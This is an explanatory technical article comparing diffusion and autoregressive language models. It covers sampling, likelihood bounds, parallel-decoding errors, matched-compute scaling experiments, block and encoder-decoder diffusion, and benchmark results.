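# Diffusion and autoregressive language models compared on scaling, instruction-following and controllability

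## How the two kinds of model generate text

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and generates new text by sampling from those probabilities. It works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Almost all widely used large language models are autoregressive (AR), meaning that they write one token at a time from left to right, and each token depends on all the ones before it. Diffusion language models borrow a method from image generation and are trained to restore damaged text. They write by starting from a sequence of blanks or random tokens and repairing it over several rounds, changing many positions in each. Google, NVIDIA and the start-up Inception have all released diffusion language models. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models generate thousands of tokens per second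 on standard graphics chips.

Most of the appeal of diffusion models is speed. A model that finalizes many tokens per round can finish a page in far fewer rounds than the page has words. Because it works on a whole passage at once, it can also revise earlier words or fit the beginning of a text to a fixed ending. The doubts are about quality, because for most of the method's history diffusion models needed far more training than autoregressive models to predict text equally well.

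### One token after another

An AR model rests on the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a text x of n tokens into a product:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The rule is exact for any distribution over texts, and the network only has to turn the tokens so far into a probability for every possible next token. Training is very efficient because the whole passage is already available, so a transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) can make its n predictions in one parallel pass. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, gives this as one reason the approach scaled so well.

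When an autoregressive model generates text, however, it can't compute the third factor in the product until it has sampled x₂. Generating n tokens therefore takes n sequential passes through the network.

The key-value (KV) cache keeps this practical. Each transformer layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which attention uses to compute the representations of other tokens. In an AR model, a token draws only on earlier positions, so its key and value stay the same as the text grows. Software can therefore store them and process only the newest token in each pass. Without the cache, processing the thousandth token would mean processing the other 999 again. The cache reduces the computation in each pass but leaves the number of passes at n. It also does not address the other limitation that Kuleshov and colleagues stress, that an AR model cannot revise a token it has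 already generated and can at best write a correction later in the text.

### Filling in blanks

Every diffusion model has a forward process and a reverse process. The forward process corrupts data step by step and involves no learning. The network learns the reverse process, which turns pure noise back into data. Masked diffusion corrupts data by replacing tokens with a special blank symbol, the mask.

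Each training step starts with a real passage and a masking rate t drawn at random between 0 and 1. The training software replaces each token with a mask, independently, with probability t. The network receives the masked passage, written zₜ, and outputs a probability distribution over the vocabulary for every masked position. The software then adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the original tokens. BERT, Google's 2018 text-understanding model, was trained in a similar way but with a fixed, low rate of corruption, whereas here t varies over the whole range, so the network trains on passages that are almost intact and on passages that are almost entirely masked.

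A masked diffusion model starts generating from a sequence of blanks. At each denoising step the network predicts every blank at once, and the sampler (the procedure that turns predictions into text) keeps some of the predicted tokens and leaves the other positions blank, so the next step has more context. A sampler could choose at random which tokens to keep, but samplers usually fill the most confident blanks first. *ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes rules that fill a fixed number of blanks per step from rules that fill every blank whose confidence passes a threshold, or the single most confident blank if none does. In plain masked diffusion a filled blank stays filled, but some samplers use remasking, which blanks out a few finished tokens so that the model can fill them again with more of the text in place.

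A masked diffusion model predicts each blank from the words on both sides of it. This is useful, but it rules out the ordinary KV cache, because every token's representation depends on positions that will change at the next step. A plain masked diffusion model therefore has to process the full passage again at each step. It makes fewer passes than an AR model, but each pass takes more computation. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) conclude in *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* that, without further optimisation, such models cannot run faster than AR models.

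### The training loss as a bound

The usual measure of a language model is its negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average surprise of the model at real text, −log p(x) divided by the number of tokens. An AR model gives p(x) directly, by multiplying its predictions. A masked diffusion model can reach the same text along a vast number of routes, one for every order of filling the blanks, and nobody can add them all up. Its developers use this quantity instead:

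L(x) = average over t and zₜ of [ (1/t) · sum over masked positions i of −log p(xᵢ | zₜ) ]

This is the training exercise weighted by 1/t. L(x) is never smaller than −log p(x). To see why, suppose the model fills one blank at a time in a random order. The chain rule holds for any order, just as it does from left to right, so the probability of writing x in a given order is a product of the network's predictions. The probability p(x) is the average of these products over all orders. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. With the signs reversed, −log p(x) is at most the summed surprise averaged over orders, which is L(x).

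That average is L(x). To see why, suppose each position has a random time between 0 and 1 and is filled when a clock running from 1 down to 0 reaches that time. When a position with time t is filled, each other position is still blank with probability t, exactly as in training. But in a randomly masked passage, the position itself is blank only a fraction t of the time, and dividing by t makes up for the cases in which it is visible.

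Minus L(x) is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, on the log-likelihood. Papers usually report L(x) as a diffusion model's NLL, which overstates the true value by an unknown amount, though *DUEL* (2026) gives a way to score masked diffusion models exactly. The gap depends on how much the probability of a text varies with the order in which its tokens are filled in. The weight 1/t also makes the loss noisy, because it grows without limit as t approaches 0. Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, therefore drop the weight during training, so that every masked token counts the same, and restore it for evaluation.

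### Random tokens, noisy vectors and blocks

Uniform-state diffusion adds noise by replacing tokens with others drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, until the passage is a string of unrelated words. The reverse process starts from such a string and changes tokens until the result resembles real text. Any position can change more than once, so the model can correct earlier mistakes without an extra mechanism. Prediction is harder than in masked diffusion, because random words don't mark the damaged positions as clearly as masks do. Austin, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Structured Denoising Diffusion Models in Discrete State-Spaces*, tried both kinds of noise on Wikipedia text split into characters, and got a bound of 1.45 bits per character with masks against 1.61 with random characters (lower is better). The gap has narrowed since, but Kuleshov and colleagues say that masked diffusion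 still has better likelihoods, while uniform-state diffusion has the advantage in fast sampling and in guidance, the practice of shifting predictions during generation toward a wanted attribute.

Continuous diffusion uses Gaussian noise, as image models do, but represents each token as a vector of numbers, its embedding. The forward process shrinks the vectors while adding random noise until only noise remains. The network learns to estimate the clean vectors, and a last step rounds each one to a token. Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*, found that the vectors often failed to settle on any one word. They got better results by training the network to predict the clean vectors directly and by moving its intermediate estimates to the nearest word embedding. If the loss is only the squared error of the reconstruction, a network can reduce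 it to zero by setting every embedding to zero. Gulrajani and Hashimoto (2023), in *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models*, avoided this by training on a bound on the negative log-likelihood of the actual tokens, which the network cannot improve by collapsing the embeddings. Their model, Plaid, outputs probabilities over tokens and estimates the clean vector as the average of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities.

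Block diffusion is a compromise between diffusion and the AR method. The diffusion models described so far generate a passage of fixed length, but answers to questions vary in length. *Block Diffusion* (2025) divides the text into blocks, generates them from left to right, and uses diffusion inside each one. The log-probability of the text is then a sum over blocks, each conditioned on all earlier blocks, and the training loss is a sum of masked-diffusion losses of the kind given above. The method is an AR model when each block is one token, and plain diffusion when a single block covers the whole text. A finished block no longer changes, so its keys and values can be cached. Any kind of noise can be used inside a block: Google's Gemma Diffusion repairs random tokens in blocks of 256, while NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion fills masks in blocks of 16. Block diffusion loses some of the advantages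 of plain diffusion. According to *Set Diffusion* (2026), no block can begin before the previous one ends, and editing at an arbitrary place in the text becomes difficult.

### New York and Los Angeles

Suppose half the texts in a collection are the two tokens "New York" and the other half are "Los Angeles", and a masked diffusion model has learned this distribution perfectly. Given two blanks, the network correctly assigns probability one half each to "New" and "Los" for the first, and one half each to "York" and "Angeles" for the second. If the sampler fills both blanks in one step, it draws from each distribution separately, so New York, Los Angeles, New Angeles and Los York come out equally often, and half of the output is mismatched. If the sampler fills one blank and runs the network again before filling the other, it never produces a mismatched pair, because once "New" is in place,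 the probability of "York" is 1. This takes two passes through the network instead of one.

More training would not fix this error, because the predictions are already exact and the error comes from multiplying them together as if they were independent. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a prompt whose answer is either Harry Potter or Star Wars, for which parallel filling makes "Harry Wars" the most likely output. *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) tests this on strings of bits in which each block had to obey a parity rule. The samplers used the true probabilities, so no error could come from a badly trained network. When the rule was nearly strict, drawing bits independently broke it in close to half of the blocks, while drawing from the true joint distribution reproduced the target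 exactly.

A step that fills several tokens in parallel causes more error the more strongly those tokens depend on one another. Total correlation measures this dependence as the sum of the tokens' separate uncertainties minus their joint uncertainty. In the example, each blank alone carries one bit of uncertainty and the pair together carries one bit, so the total correlation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Kang and colleagues prove that when a sampler fills tokens in several steps, its output distribution must differ from the true one by at least the total correlation of the tokens filled in each step, given the tokens already in place, summed over all steps. The lowest error that any grouping of the tokens can reach never rises as the number of steps grows, and it reaches zero when each step fills one token. The proof assumes an ideal network, so this limit comes from the procedure itself, and a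 real model adds further error.

The same analysis shows that the risk varies by task. Copying a list has no total correlation because the input fixes every output token, so a sampler can safely fill in the whole copy at once. Shuffling a list has high total correlation. According to the formula, an ideal model that shuffles ten items one token at a time always produces a valid shuffle, but it succeeds only about 25% of the time with two tokens per step and about 0.04% of the time with all ten at once.

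Confidence rules help with some of this. In the city example, the model is at most 50% confident about any blank, so a sampler with a higher threshold would fill one blank, run the network again and get the pair right. But confidence rules can also cause errors. Kang and colleagues consider the task of replacing one randomly chosen item in a list. In a list of ten, the correct prediction at every position is a 90% probability of keeping the item. A sampler that always takes the most likely token, with a threshold of 80%, therefore fills all ten positions with their original items in the first step.

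Using fewer denoising steps is therefore faster but riskier, as early results showed. The masked model of Austin and colleagues generated a 256-character sample in 3.4 seconds with 1,000 steps, 0.6 seconds with 256 steps and 0.08 seconds with 20 steps, while the bound on the NLL rose from 1.45 to 1.47 to 1.56 bits per character. Their AR transformer took 0.36 seconds and scored 1.23. Of the three diffusion settings, only the 20-step one was faster than the AR model, and all three were worse in quality, though more steps narrowed the gap.

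### Perplexity, compute and tuning

Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the NLL per token, instead of NLL. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. In *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) list a perplexity of 17.5 for an AR transformer on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and 23.2 for a masked diffusion model after the same number of training steps. In nats, the unit of NLL with natural logarithms, that is 2.86 against 3.14 per token. The diffusion figure comes from the bound, so part of the difference may be slack in the bound. Different kinds of noise also lead to different bounds, so Sahoo and colleagues consider perplexity informative within one family of diffusion models but possibly misleading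 between families.

The amount of training matters as much as the score, and it is measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication. Counting operations allows a better comparison than counting hours, which depend on the hardware. Yang and colleagues needed about 32 hours on eight of NVIDIA's GB200 chips to perform 10²⁰ FLOPs when training a masked diffusion model with 231 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). To compare two methods, researchers calculate the compute multiple, which is the number of FLOPs a diffusion model needs to reach a given NLL divided by the number an AR model needs. A multiple of 10 means that the diffusion model needs ten times the training compute to predict text as well.

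NLL and compute multiples mostly describe base models, which have only been pretrained on a large body of text. A base model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on requests paired with good answers, often followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward signal strengthens the better ones. For a diffusion model, training on example answers uses the same denoising loss as pretraining. Reinforcement learning is harder to carry over because the standard methods need the probability of the model's own answer, which is generally infeasible to compute for diffusion models. A gap between a tuned diffusion model and a tuned AR model may come from the pretraining or the tuning, and a question-answering score does not separate the two.

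### From 2021 to 2026

Diffusion over discrete symbols dates to 2015 work on binary variables, but its use for text began in earnest in 2021, when Austin and colleagues set out a general framework covering both masks and random tokens. They also showed that an AR model is equivalent to a diffusion process that masks tokens in a fixed order, from the end of the text to the beginning. In 2022, Li and colleagues' Diffusion-LM moved to continuous vectors, chiefly to give more control over the output. In 2023, Gulrajani and Hashimoto's billion-parameter Plaid model beat the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) on likelihood. Their scaling experiments also put the compute multiple relative to AR models at 64, and work on continuous diffusion for text then almost stopped. Dieleman, a Google DeepMind researcher who had worked on two of the 2022 continuous models, suspects that this figure played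 a part, along with the arrival of ChatGPT, which shifted attention from theoretical elegance to raw performance, but he calls the explanation highly speculative. Discrete methods took over in late 2023 and 2024. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2024) reduced masked diffusion to a simple weighted loss and lowered perplexity on the One Billion Word benchmark of English sentences to 31.8, from 76.9 for the 2021 masked model. A comparable AR transformer scored 22.8. Masked models with 8 billion parameters appeared in 2025. In 2026, Yang and colleagues revived continuous diffusion by rebuilding Plaid with the network design of current discrete models. This lowered its perplexity on OpenWebText from 24.4 to 22.1, slightly better than masked diffusion but still well short of the AR transformer.

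## Training experiments at matched compute

The fairest way to compare how well diffusion and AR models use training compute is to fix the compute and search for the best model size separately for each method. Each method has its own best size for a given amount of compute, so a comparison at one shared size favors one of them and is weak evidence of which uses compute better. The published estimates of how many times more compute one method needs to match the other come from these separate searches.

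### How an IsoFLOP experiment works

Researchers call the design IsoFLOP, meaning equal FLOPs, and took it from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study of AR models. It starts from a rule of thumb for the cost of training:

C = 6 · N · D

Let C be the number of FLOPs, N the number of parameters (excluding token embeddings) and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter to make its predictions and about four more to work out how to adjust its weights, so C ≈ 6ND. With C fixed, a network twice as large can train on only half as many tokens. As the size grows, the loss first falls because the network has more capacity to learn from the text, then rises because it sees too little text.

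Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models in this way for *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. At their smallest budget, 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, both kinds of model had the lowest loss at an intermediate size. The AR models reached 2.878 nats per token with 66 million parameters, 2.837 with 170 million and 2.899 with 629 million. The masked diffusion models, scored with the usual bound, reached 3.447 with 34 million parameters, 3.381 with 66 million and 3.616 with 336 million. The gap between the best model of each kind is 0.54 nats, whereas a comparison at 336 million parameters would have put it at 0.76.

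The experimenters fit a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of N and take its lowest point as the best loss the method can reach with that budget. They repeat this at several budgets, typically five between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOPs, and fit a power law through the best losses:

L = a · C^α

On logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line that slopes gently down because the exponent α is a small negative number. Each method has its own line, and the horizontal distance between two lines gives the compute multiple.

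### The origin of the sixteenfold gap

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text*, were the first to run this experiment for masked diffusion. They trained masked diffusion and autoregressive models on SlimPajama, whose 627 billion tokens were more than any run needed, using the same tokenizer and passages of 2,048 tokens. The networks differed only in that the diffusion model had an extra embedding for the mask and let every position attend to every other. The lines of loss against compute had nearly the same slope, but masked diffusion needed about 16 times the compute to reach the same loss. At each compute budget, the best masked diffusion model was about half the size of the best autoregressive model.

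Nie and colleagues expected the gap to shrink, since nobody had yet optimised the models, data or software for masked diffusion. They pointed out that their factor of 16 was already well below the 64 that Gulrajani and Hashimoto had reported for continuous diffusion. Wang and colleagues complain that people now quote the factor of 16 as a property of the whole family.

Nie and colleagues also tested whether models with equal loss write equally well. They gave a masked model with 1.1 billion parameters 16 times the pretraining of an AR model of the same size, fine-tuned both on conversations with ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o grade their answers to the open-ended questions of MT-Bench. The AR model scored 1.57, and the masked model scored 1.56 with 128 denoising steps and 1.60 with 256, so the extra pretraining was enough for the masked model to match the AR model.

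In a second test, two models with 220 million parameters had similar perplexity on held-out SlimPajama text, 17.3 for the AR model and 18.0 for the masked one. On web pages from early 2024, which were newer than the training data, the masked model did better, with a perplexity of 24.1 against the AR model's 27.0. Nie and colleagues suspect that learning to predict tokens in every order makes a model less sensitive to such changes in the data. But the masked model had also trained with 16 times the compute. Since the models were the same size, that means about 16 times as much text, which alone might explain the result.

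### A smoother loss and other kinds of noise

Two years later, Sahoo and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same data, tokenizer and budgets, but they used a different transformer design and counted operations exactly instead of using the 6ND rule. Training masked diffusion on the full bound again gave a multiple of about 16. Dropping the 1/t weight during training lowered it to about 14.

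In a passage of 2,048 tokens with a masking rate of 0.001, about two tokens are masked, and the weight makes each count a thousand times as much as a token in a fully masked passage. Dropping the weight removes these spikes without changing what the network should learn, because the best possible prediction for any masked passage is the true distribution of the missing tokens, however much that passage counts. The change also made the best models smaller, so generating text with them takes less compute.

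In their abstract, Sahoo and colleagues describe this as an efficiency gain of about 12%, which matches the drop from 16 to 14. One sentence in their introduction instead puts the multiple "within about 12% of AR", which contradicts their own results, because a masked model still needs about 14 times the compute of an autoregressive one.

The other kinds of diffusion did worse. Duo, a uniform-state model, needed about 23 times the compute of the AR model, and Eso-LM, a masked model, needed about 32 times. Eso-LM shuffles each passage so that the intact tokens come before the blanks, and each position attends only to earlier positions in the shuffled order. The keys and values of finished tokens therefore never change, which lets the model use a KV cache, but the sparser attention makes its predictions worse. According to Wang and colleagues, Yang and colleagues arrived at a factor of about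 20 for continuous diffusion, less than a third of the 2023 figure.

These rankings compare different bounds and leave out generation speed. Sahoo and colleagues found Duo and Eso-LM ahead of masked diffusion on speed over much of the range.

### Scoring the order that the model uses

Another problem with the bound is that it averages over random orders of filling the blanks, whereas the large open masked models choose the order by a fixed rule, usually filling the blank with the most confident prediction first.

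DUEL, the exact scoring method that the previous section mentioned, gets around this by exploiting the fixed rule. If the rule for choosing positions is deterministic, only one order can lead to any given text, and every other order has probability zero. To find it, the software replays the generation of that text:

1. It starts with all positions blank and runs the network.
2. It applies the rule to see which blank the sampler would fill next.
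3. It records the probability that the network gives to the true token at that position, and puts the true token there.
4. It repeats this until no blanks remain, and adds up the logarithms of the recorded probabilities.

The sum is the exact log-probability of the text under that rule. The method needs no retraining and works on any masked model.

The exact likelihood includes the errors of parallel filling when the rule fills several tokens at once, as the city example from the last section shows. Suppose the rule fills one blank per step and breaks ties from the left. For "New York", the network gives "New" a probability of one half and then "York" a probability of 1, so the text has probability one half, which is correct. If the rule fills both blanks in one step, the likelihood is one half times one half, or a quarter. The scaling studies that use DUEL all fill one token per step, so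 their multiples describe diffusion models at their slowest and most accurate setting.

*DUEL* (2026) tests the checkpoints that Nie and colleagues released. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the best loss for masked diffusion was 2.897 nats using the bound and 2.825 using exact scoring in left-to-right order. This small difference cut the multiple from 15.9 to 9.4. On OpenWebText, the method lowered a masked model's perplexity from 22.98 to 21.86, which closes about a fifth of the gap to the AR model's 17.54.

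Exact scoring can give a higher loss than the bound, because the two describe different ways of generating. Wang and colleagues' masked model with 231 million parameters and the smallest budget had a loss of 3.506 nats with DUEL and 3.498 with the bound. At the best model size for each budget, though, DUEL always gave the lower loss. DUEL cannot score samplers that choose positions at random or that go back and blank out finished tokens. It is also slow, because scoring a text takes as many passes through the network as generating it. Wang and colleagues used about 2,400 GPU-hours to train their full-passage masked models and about 8,400 to score them.

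### Blocks and a divided network

Wang and colleagues changed the model as well as the scoring. Their first change was to use block diffusion, as most recent large diffusion models do. To predict the blanks in one block, the network needs the intact text of all earlier blocks. Training on every block at once therefore requires two copies of the passage, one intact and one masked. This doubles the number of tokens the network processes, so each training step takes about twice as much compute.

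E2D2, an encoder-decoder design, avoids most of this extra compute by dividing the network's layers into two groups. The encoder processes only the intact copy. The decoder processes only the masked copy, in which each position attends to its own block and to the encoder's output for earlier blocks. Each copy passes through only part of the network, so a training step takes about as much compute as an AR step.

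Wang and colleagues tried many ways of dividing the layers between encoder and decoder and found that the best division depends almost entirely on the block size b. The decoder should get a fraction of about 0.556 + 0.043 · log₂ b of the layers. For 32-token blocks and 20 layers, this gives 15 decoder layers and 5 encoder layers. A slightly wrong division raises the loss only a little.

The table gives their compute multiples at 10²⁰ FLOPs, each scored both ways.

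| Model | Exact likelihood (DUEL) | Bound (ELBO) |
|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion over the whole passage | 12.8 | 17.8 |
| Block diffusion, 32 tokens per block | 9.6 | 16.5 |
| Block diffusion, 16 | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Block diffusion, 8 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Block diffusion, 4 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| Encoder-decoder block diffusion, 32 | 7.8 | 12.0 |
| Encoder-decoder block diffusion, 16 | 6.3 | 9.8 |
| Encoder-decoder block diffusion, 8 | 4.6 | 7.1 |
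| Encoder-decoder block diffusion, 4 | 3.0 | 4.2 |

Exact scoring alone lowers the multiple for plain masked diffusion from 17.8 to 12.8. Blocks of 32 tokens lower it to 9.6, even though each step takes more compute, which roughly halves the number of steps. Dividing the network lowers it to 7.8. With the bound, the blocks would have seemed to help very little, lowering the multiple only from 17.8 to 16.5.

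The remaining gains come from smaller blocks, and they are harder to credit to diffusion. With blocks of four, the model writes from left to right except within each block, so it isn't surprising that the training compute it needs approaches that of an AR model. But it can finish at most four tokens per pass, and it loses most of the freedom to work on a text in any order.

The block size needed depends on the hardware. An NVIDIA H100 chip can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, and an AR model that serves few users at once leaves most of that capacity idle. Wang and colleagues estimate that block diffusion raises the operations per byte to about the block size times the number of requests served together. As the number of requests rises from 8 to 32, the block size that uses most of the chip's capacity falls from 32 tokens to 8, and larger blocks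 add little speed. They therefore treat blocks of 8 to 32 as the practical range and blocks of 4 as a reference point, though some released models were trained with blocks of 4. In the practical range, the best multiples run from 4.6 to 7.8.

### Working out a multiple

The multiple of 12.8 for masked diffusion follows almost directly from two fitted laws. Wang and colleagues' law for AR models is L = 40.95 · C^−0.0618, and their law for masked diffusion with exact scoring is L = 57.87 · C^−0.0659. At 10²⁰ FLOPs these give:

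- AR: 40.95 · (10²⁰)^−0.0618 ≈ 2.38 nats
- Masked diffusion: 57.87 · (10²⁰)^−0.0659 ≈ 2.78 nats

The AR law predicts a loss of 2.78 nats at C = (40.95 / 2.78)^(1/0.0618), which is about 7.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Dividing 10²⁰ by this gives about 12.7. Wang and colleagues get 12.8 because they use the best loss they measured for masked diffusion at that budget instead of the fitted one. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, perplexity is about 10.8 for the AR model and 16.2 for the diffusion model.

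Dividing by 0.0618 makes the multiple very sensitive to the loss. Doubling the compute lowers an AR model's loss by only about 4%, and a 1% error in the diffusion model's loss changes the multiple by about 17%. This is why rescoring the same checkpoints could remove 40% of the gap. It is also a reason to distrust small differences between studies, since multiples of 14 and 16 correspond to losses less than 1% apart.

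The compute ratio also depends on which model's loss is the target. Wang and colleagues take the diffusion model's loss at 10²⁰ FLOPs and look up how much compute an AR model needs to match it, which keeps them within or very close to the range of budgets they tested. Nie and colleagues extended the diffusion line until it reached the AR model's loss, far beyond their largest run. Applying this second method to Wang and colleagues' results gives ratios of 16.5 with the bound and 10.5 with exact scoring. The first is almost exactly the original figure, and the second is close to the 9.4 from the rescored checkpoints. Most of the apparent disagreement between 9.4 and 12.8 therefore comes from the choice of target, although the two studies also scored their models in different orders.

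### Whether the gap stays constant

If two scaling laws have the same exponent, the compute multiple between them is the same at every budget, so the extra compute that diffusion needs grows in proportion to the budget. The exponents in Wang and colleagues' fits are close to equal, at −0.0618 for AR models, −0.0623 for masked diffusion with the bound and −0.0624 for the encoder-decoder model with blocks of 32. Masked diffusion with exact scoring has a slightly steeper exponent of −0.0659, which would close the gap very slowly.

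Wang and colleagues tested this with a budget of 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, three times the largest they had used for fitting. They trained AR models and encoder-decoder models with blocks of 16 and 32, each at three sizes around the predicted best. All three kinds ended with losses about 1.1% higher than their laws predicted. Because the errors were similar, the gaps between the AR and encoder-decoder models were close to the predictions, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap persists. It was 0.262 nats against a predicted 0.257 for blocks of 16, and 0.297 against 0.294 for blocks of 32.

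That conclusion holds for the gap in nats, but the gap in compute seems to have grown a little. Under the same AR law, the new losses correspond to compute multiples of about 7.1 for blocks of 16 and 8.9 for blocks of 32, up from 6.3 and 7.8 at 10²⁰. An error of less than 1% in the loss could produce this rise, so it may be noise.

A systematic cause is also possible, because some of the uncertainty in real text is irreducible. The loss must therefore level off above zero, whereas a pure power law keeps falling toward zero. When Wang and colleagues add a floor of 1.5 nats, shared by all the models, their fit predicts the new losses to within 0.007 nats. The exponent becomes −0.147 for AR models and −0.131 for the encoder-decoder model with blocks of 16. On this fit, the AR model's loss approaches the floor faster, and the compute multiple rises with the budget. But their five budgets don't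 determine the floor, because values from 1.2 to 1.8 fit nearly as well. It remains unclear whether the gap is a constant factor at the scale of commercial models, which train with thousands of times more compute.

*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues, 2025) criticises the training recipe of Nie and colleagues, which used one learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and one batch size (the amount of text behind each adjustment) at every scale. In its 510 runs with masks, random tokens and three mixtures of the two, the best batch size grew almost in proportion to the number of training tokens, and the best learning rate grew with the batch size. A fixed recipe therefore can't be the best one across a seventeenfold range of budgets. Wang and colleagues kept the original recipe so that their figures would be comparable,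 and they list this and their use of a single random seed for every model as limitations. The multiples would hardly change if better tuning helped AR and diffusion models equally, which it might, but nobody has run that comparison.

The tuned experiments suggest that diffusion with random tokens needs more compute than diffusion with masking, and that this penalty shrinks with scale. Von Rütte and colleagues found that the loss of the uniform-state model, which uses random tokens, was 3.2% above that of the masked model at 10¹⁸ FLOPs but only 1.7% above it at 10²¹. Given their scaling exponents of about −0.05, the uniform-state model needs about 1.9 times the masked model's compute to reach the same loss at the smaller budget and 1.4 times at the larger. In Sahoo and colleagues' results, the ratio is 23 to 14, or about 1.6, at a budget in between. The two studies agree fairly well, even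 though they used different data and training recipes.

Von Rütte and colleagues then trained a uniform-state model with 10 billion parameters and 10²² FLOPs, and it followed their predictions. They suggest that diffusion may match or even overtake AR models at large scale, because this model falls on the trend that DeepSeek published for its AR models. The comparison is weak evidence because they trained no AR model of their own, their model and DeepSeek's learned from different text with different tokenizers, and their loss includes passages in which the model was given the opening words instead of having to predict them.

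### From loss to test scores

A compute multiple matters only if the loss predicts what a model can do, so Wang and colleagues compared the best model of each kind at each compute budget on eight multiple-choice and word-prediction tests. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the AR model averaged 44.5%, masked diffusion 40.9%, block diffusion with blocks of 32 tokens 41.3%, and the encoder-decoder version 41.5% with blocks of 32 and 42.3% with blocks of 4. This ranking matches the ranking by loss, and it held at the three largest budgets.

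The compute gap is smaller when measured by test scores. An AR model trained with 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs averaged 40.5%, almost the same as masked diffusion with 10²⁰, so the multiple is closer to 3 than to 13. This estimate is rough because the models are small and score only a little above chance on several of the tests.

Sahoo and colleagues' largest experiment suggests that the gap in scores is much wider for bigger models. They trained four 1.7-billion-parameter models, one of each kind, on 2.1 trillion tokens of web text and mathematics. By the 6ND rule, this takes about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, about 200 times the largest budget in their scaling experiments. The first six rows show percent accuracy on multiple-choice tests without further training, and the last row shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after fine-tuning.

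| Test | Chance | AR | Masked | Uniform-state (Duo) | Eso-LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-easy (school science) | 24.7 | 72.7 | 50.5 | 53.4 | 46.0 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 50.4 | 71.9 | 62.8 | 59.6 | 53.4 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 26.6 | 40.4 | 32.0 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 51.6 | 78.1 | 62.2 | 62.7 | 55.6 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 24.2 | 36.2 | 34.7 | 35.0 | 26.1 |
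| SIQA (social situations) | 32.2 | 41.9 | 39.2 | 39.0 | 36.1 |
| GSM8K after fine-tuning | – | 62.9 | 58.8 | 65.8 | 33.4 |

The AR model leads on all six multiple-choice tests, by 22 points over masked diffusion on ARC-easy but only 1.5 on RACE. The uniform-state diffusion model beats the masked one on four of the six, despite having a worse loss.

Part of the multiple-choice gap may come from how answers are scored. The model picks the answer with the highest estimated likelihood, so a loose bound on that likelihood can make it pick the wrong one. *DUEL* reports that exact scoring raised the average accuracy of LLaDA, a masked model with 8 billion parameters, over six tests. The gain was 2.5 points when the model first filled the blank it was most confident about and 4.2 points when it worked from left to right. The largest gain on any one test was 9.7 points. In Wang and colleagues' much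 smaller models, the average gain was about one point or less. Gains of this size would not close the 22-point gap.

Scoring choices may also help explain a more favourable result from Nie and colleagues. Their masked model with 1.1 billion parameters beat TinyLlama, an AR model of the same size trained with the same compute, on four of eight tests and tied on a fifth. For most of the tests, they had two ways to compute the likelihood of an answer and used whichever gave the higher accuracy on that test, an advantage TinyLlama did not have.

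GSM8K is the only test in the table on which a diffusion model beats the AR model. Sahoo and colleagues fine-tuned every model on 385,000 worked problems, most of them written by GPT-4, and tried several learning rates for each. The uniform-state model then solved 65.8% of the test problems, against 62.9% for the AR model. That gap is about 38 of the 1,319 test problems, and chance could plausibly produce it between two equally good models. The uniform-state model's 7-point lead over the masked model is more convincing. Sahoo and colleagues generated every answer from left to right, one token at a time, reasoning that filling the most confident blank first gives nearly the same order. The result therefore gives no evidence about parallel generation.

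### A small comparison on children's stories

Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, ran a much smaller experiment with one AR and one masked model. Both trained for 20,000 steps on 50 million tokens of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, on the same H100 chip. The AR model took 107.9 minutes and the masked model 113.0, so each diffusion step took only about 5% longer. This is consistent with the large compute multiples, which measure how much training a model needs to reach a given loss. Vicentino's two losses are not comparable, because the masked model's loss averages over passages with anywhere from a few to all of their tokens masked.

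The masked model also had 31.6% more parameters, 162.7 million against 123.6 million. Vicentino attributes this to requirements inherent in diffusion, mainly the extra layers that give the network the text's noise level. But masked models can work without those layers. Nie and colleagues left them out because the network can infer the noise level from the number of blanks.

The clearest difference was in variety. Of 1,000 stories from the AR model, 99.8% began with the word "Once", and only 3.3% had a unique five-word opening, compared with 93.4% of the masked model's stories. However, the masked model's stories often started in the middle of the action and contained grammatical errors. Vicentino argues that an AR model commits to the most likely opening and that diffusion avoids this. But many of the training stories open with "Once upon a time", so some of the AR model's uniformity accurately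 imitates its training data. The masked model's sampler also used a repetition penalty and a higher starting temperature than the AR model's, both of which increase variety.

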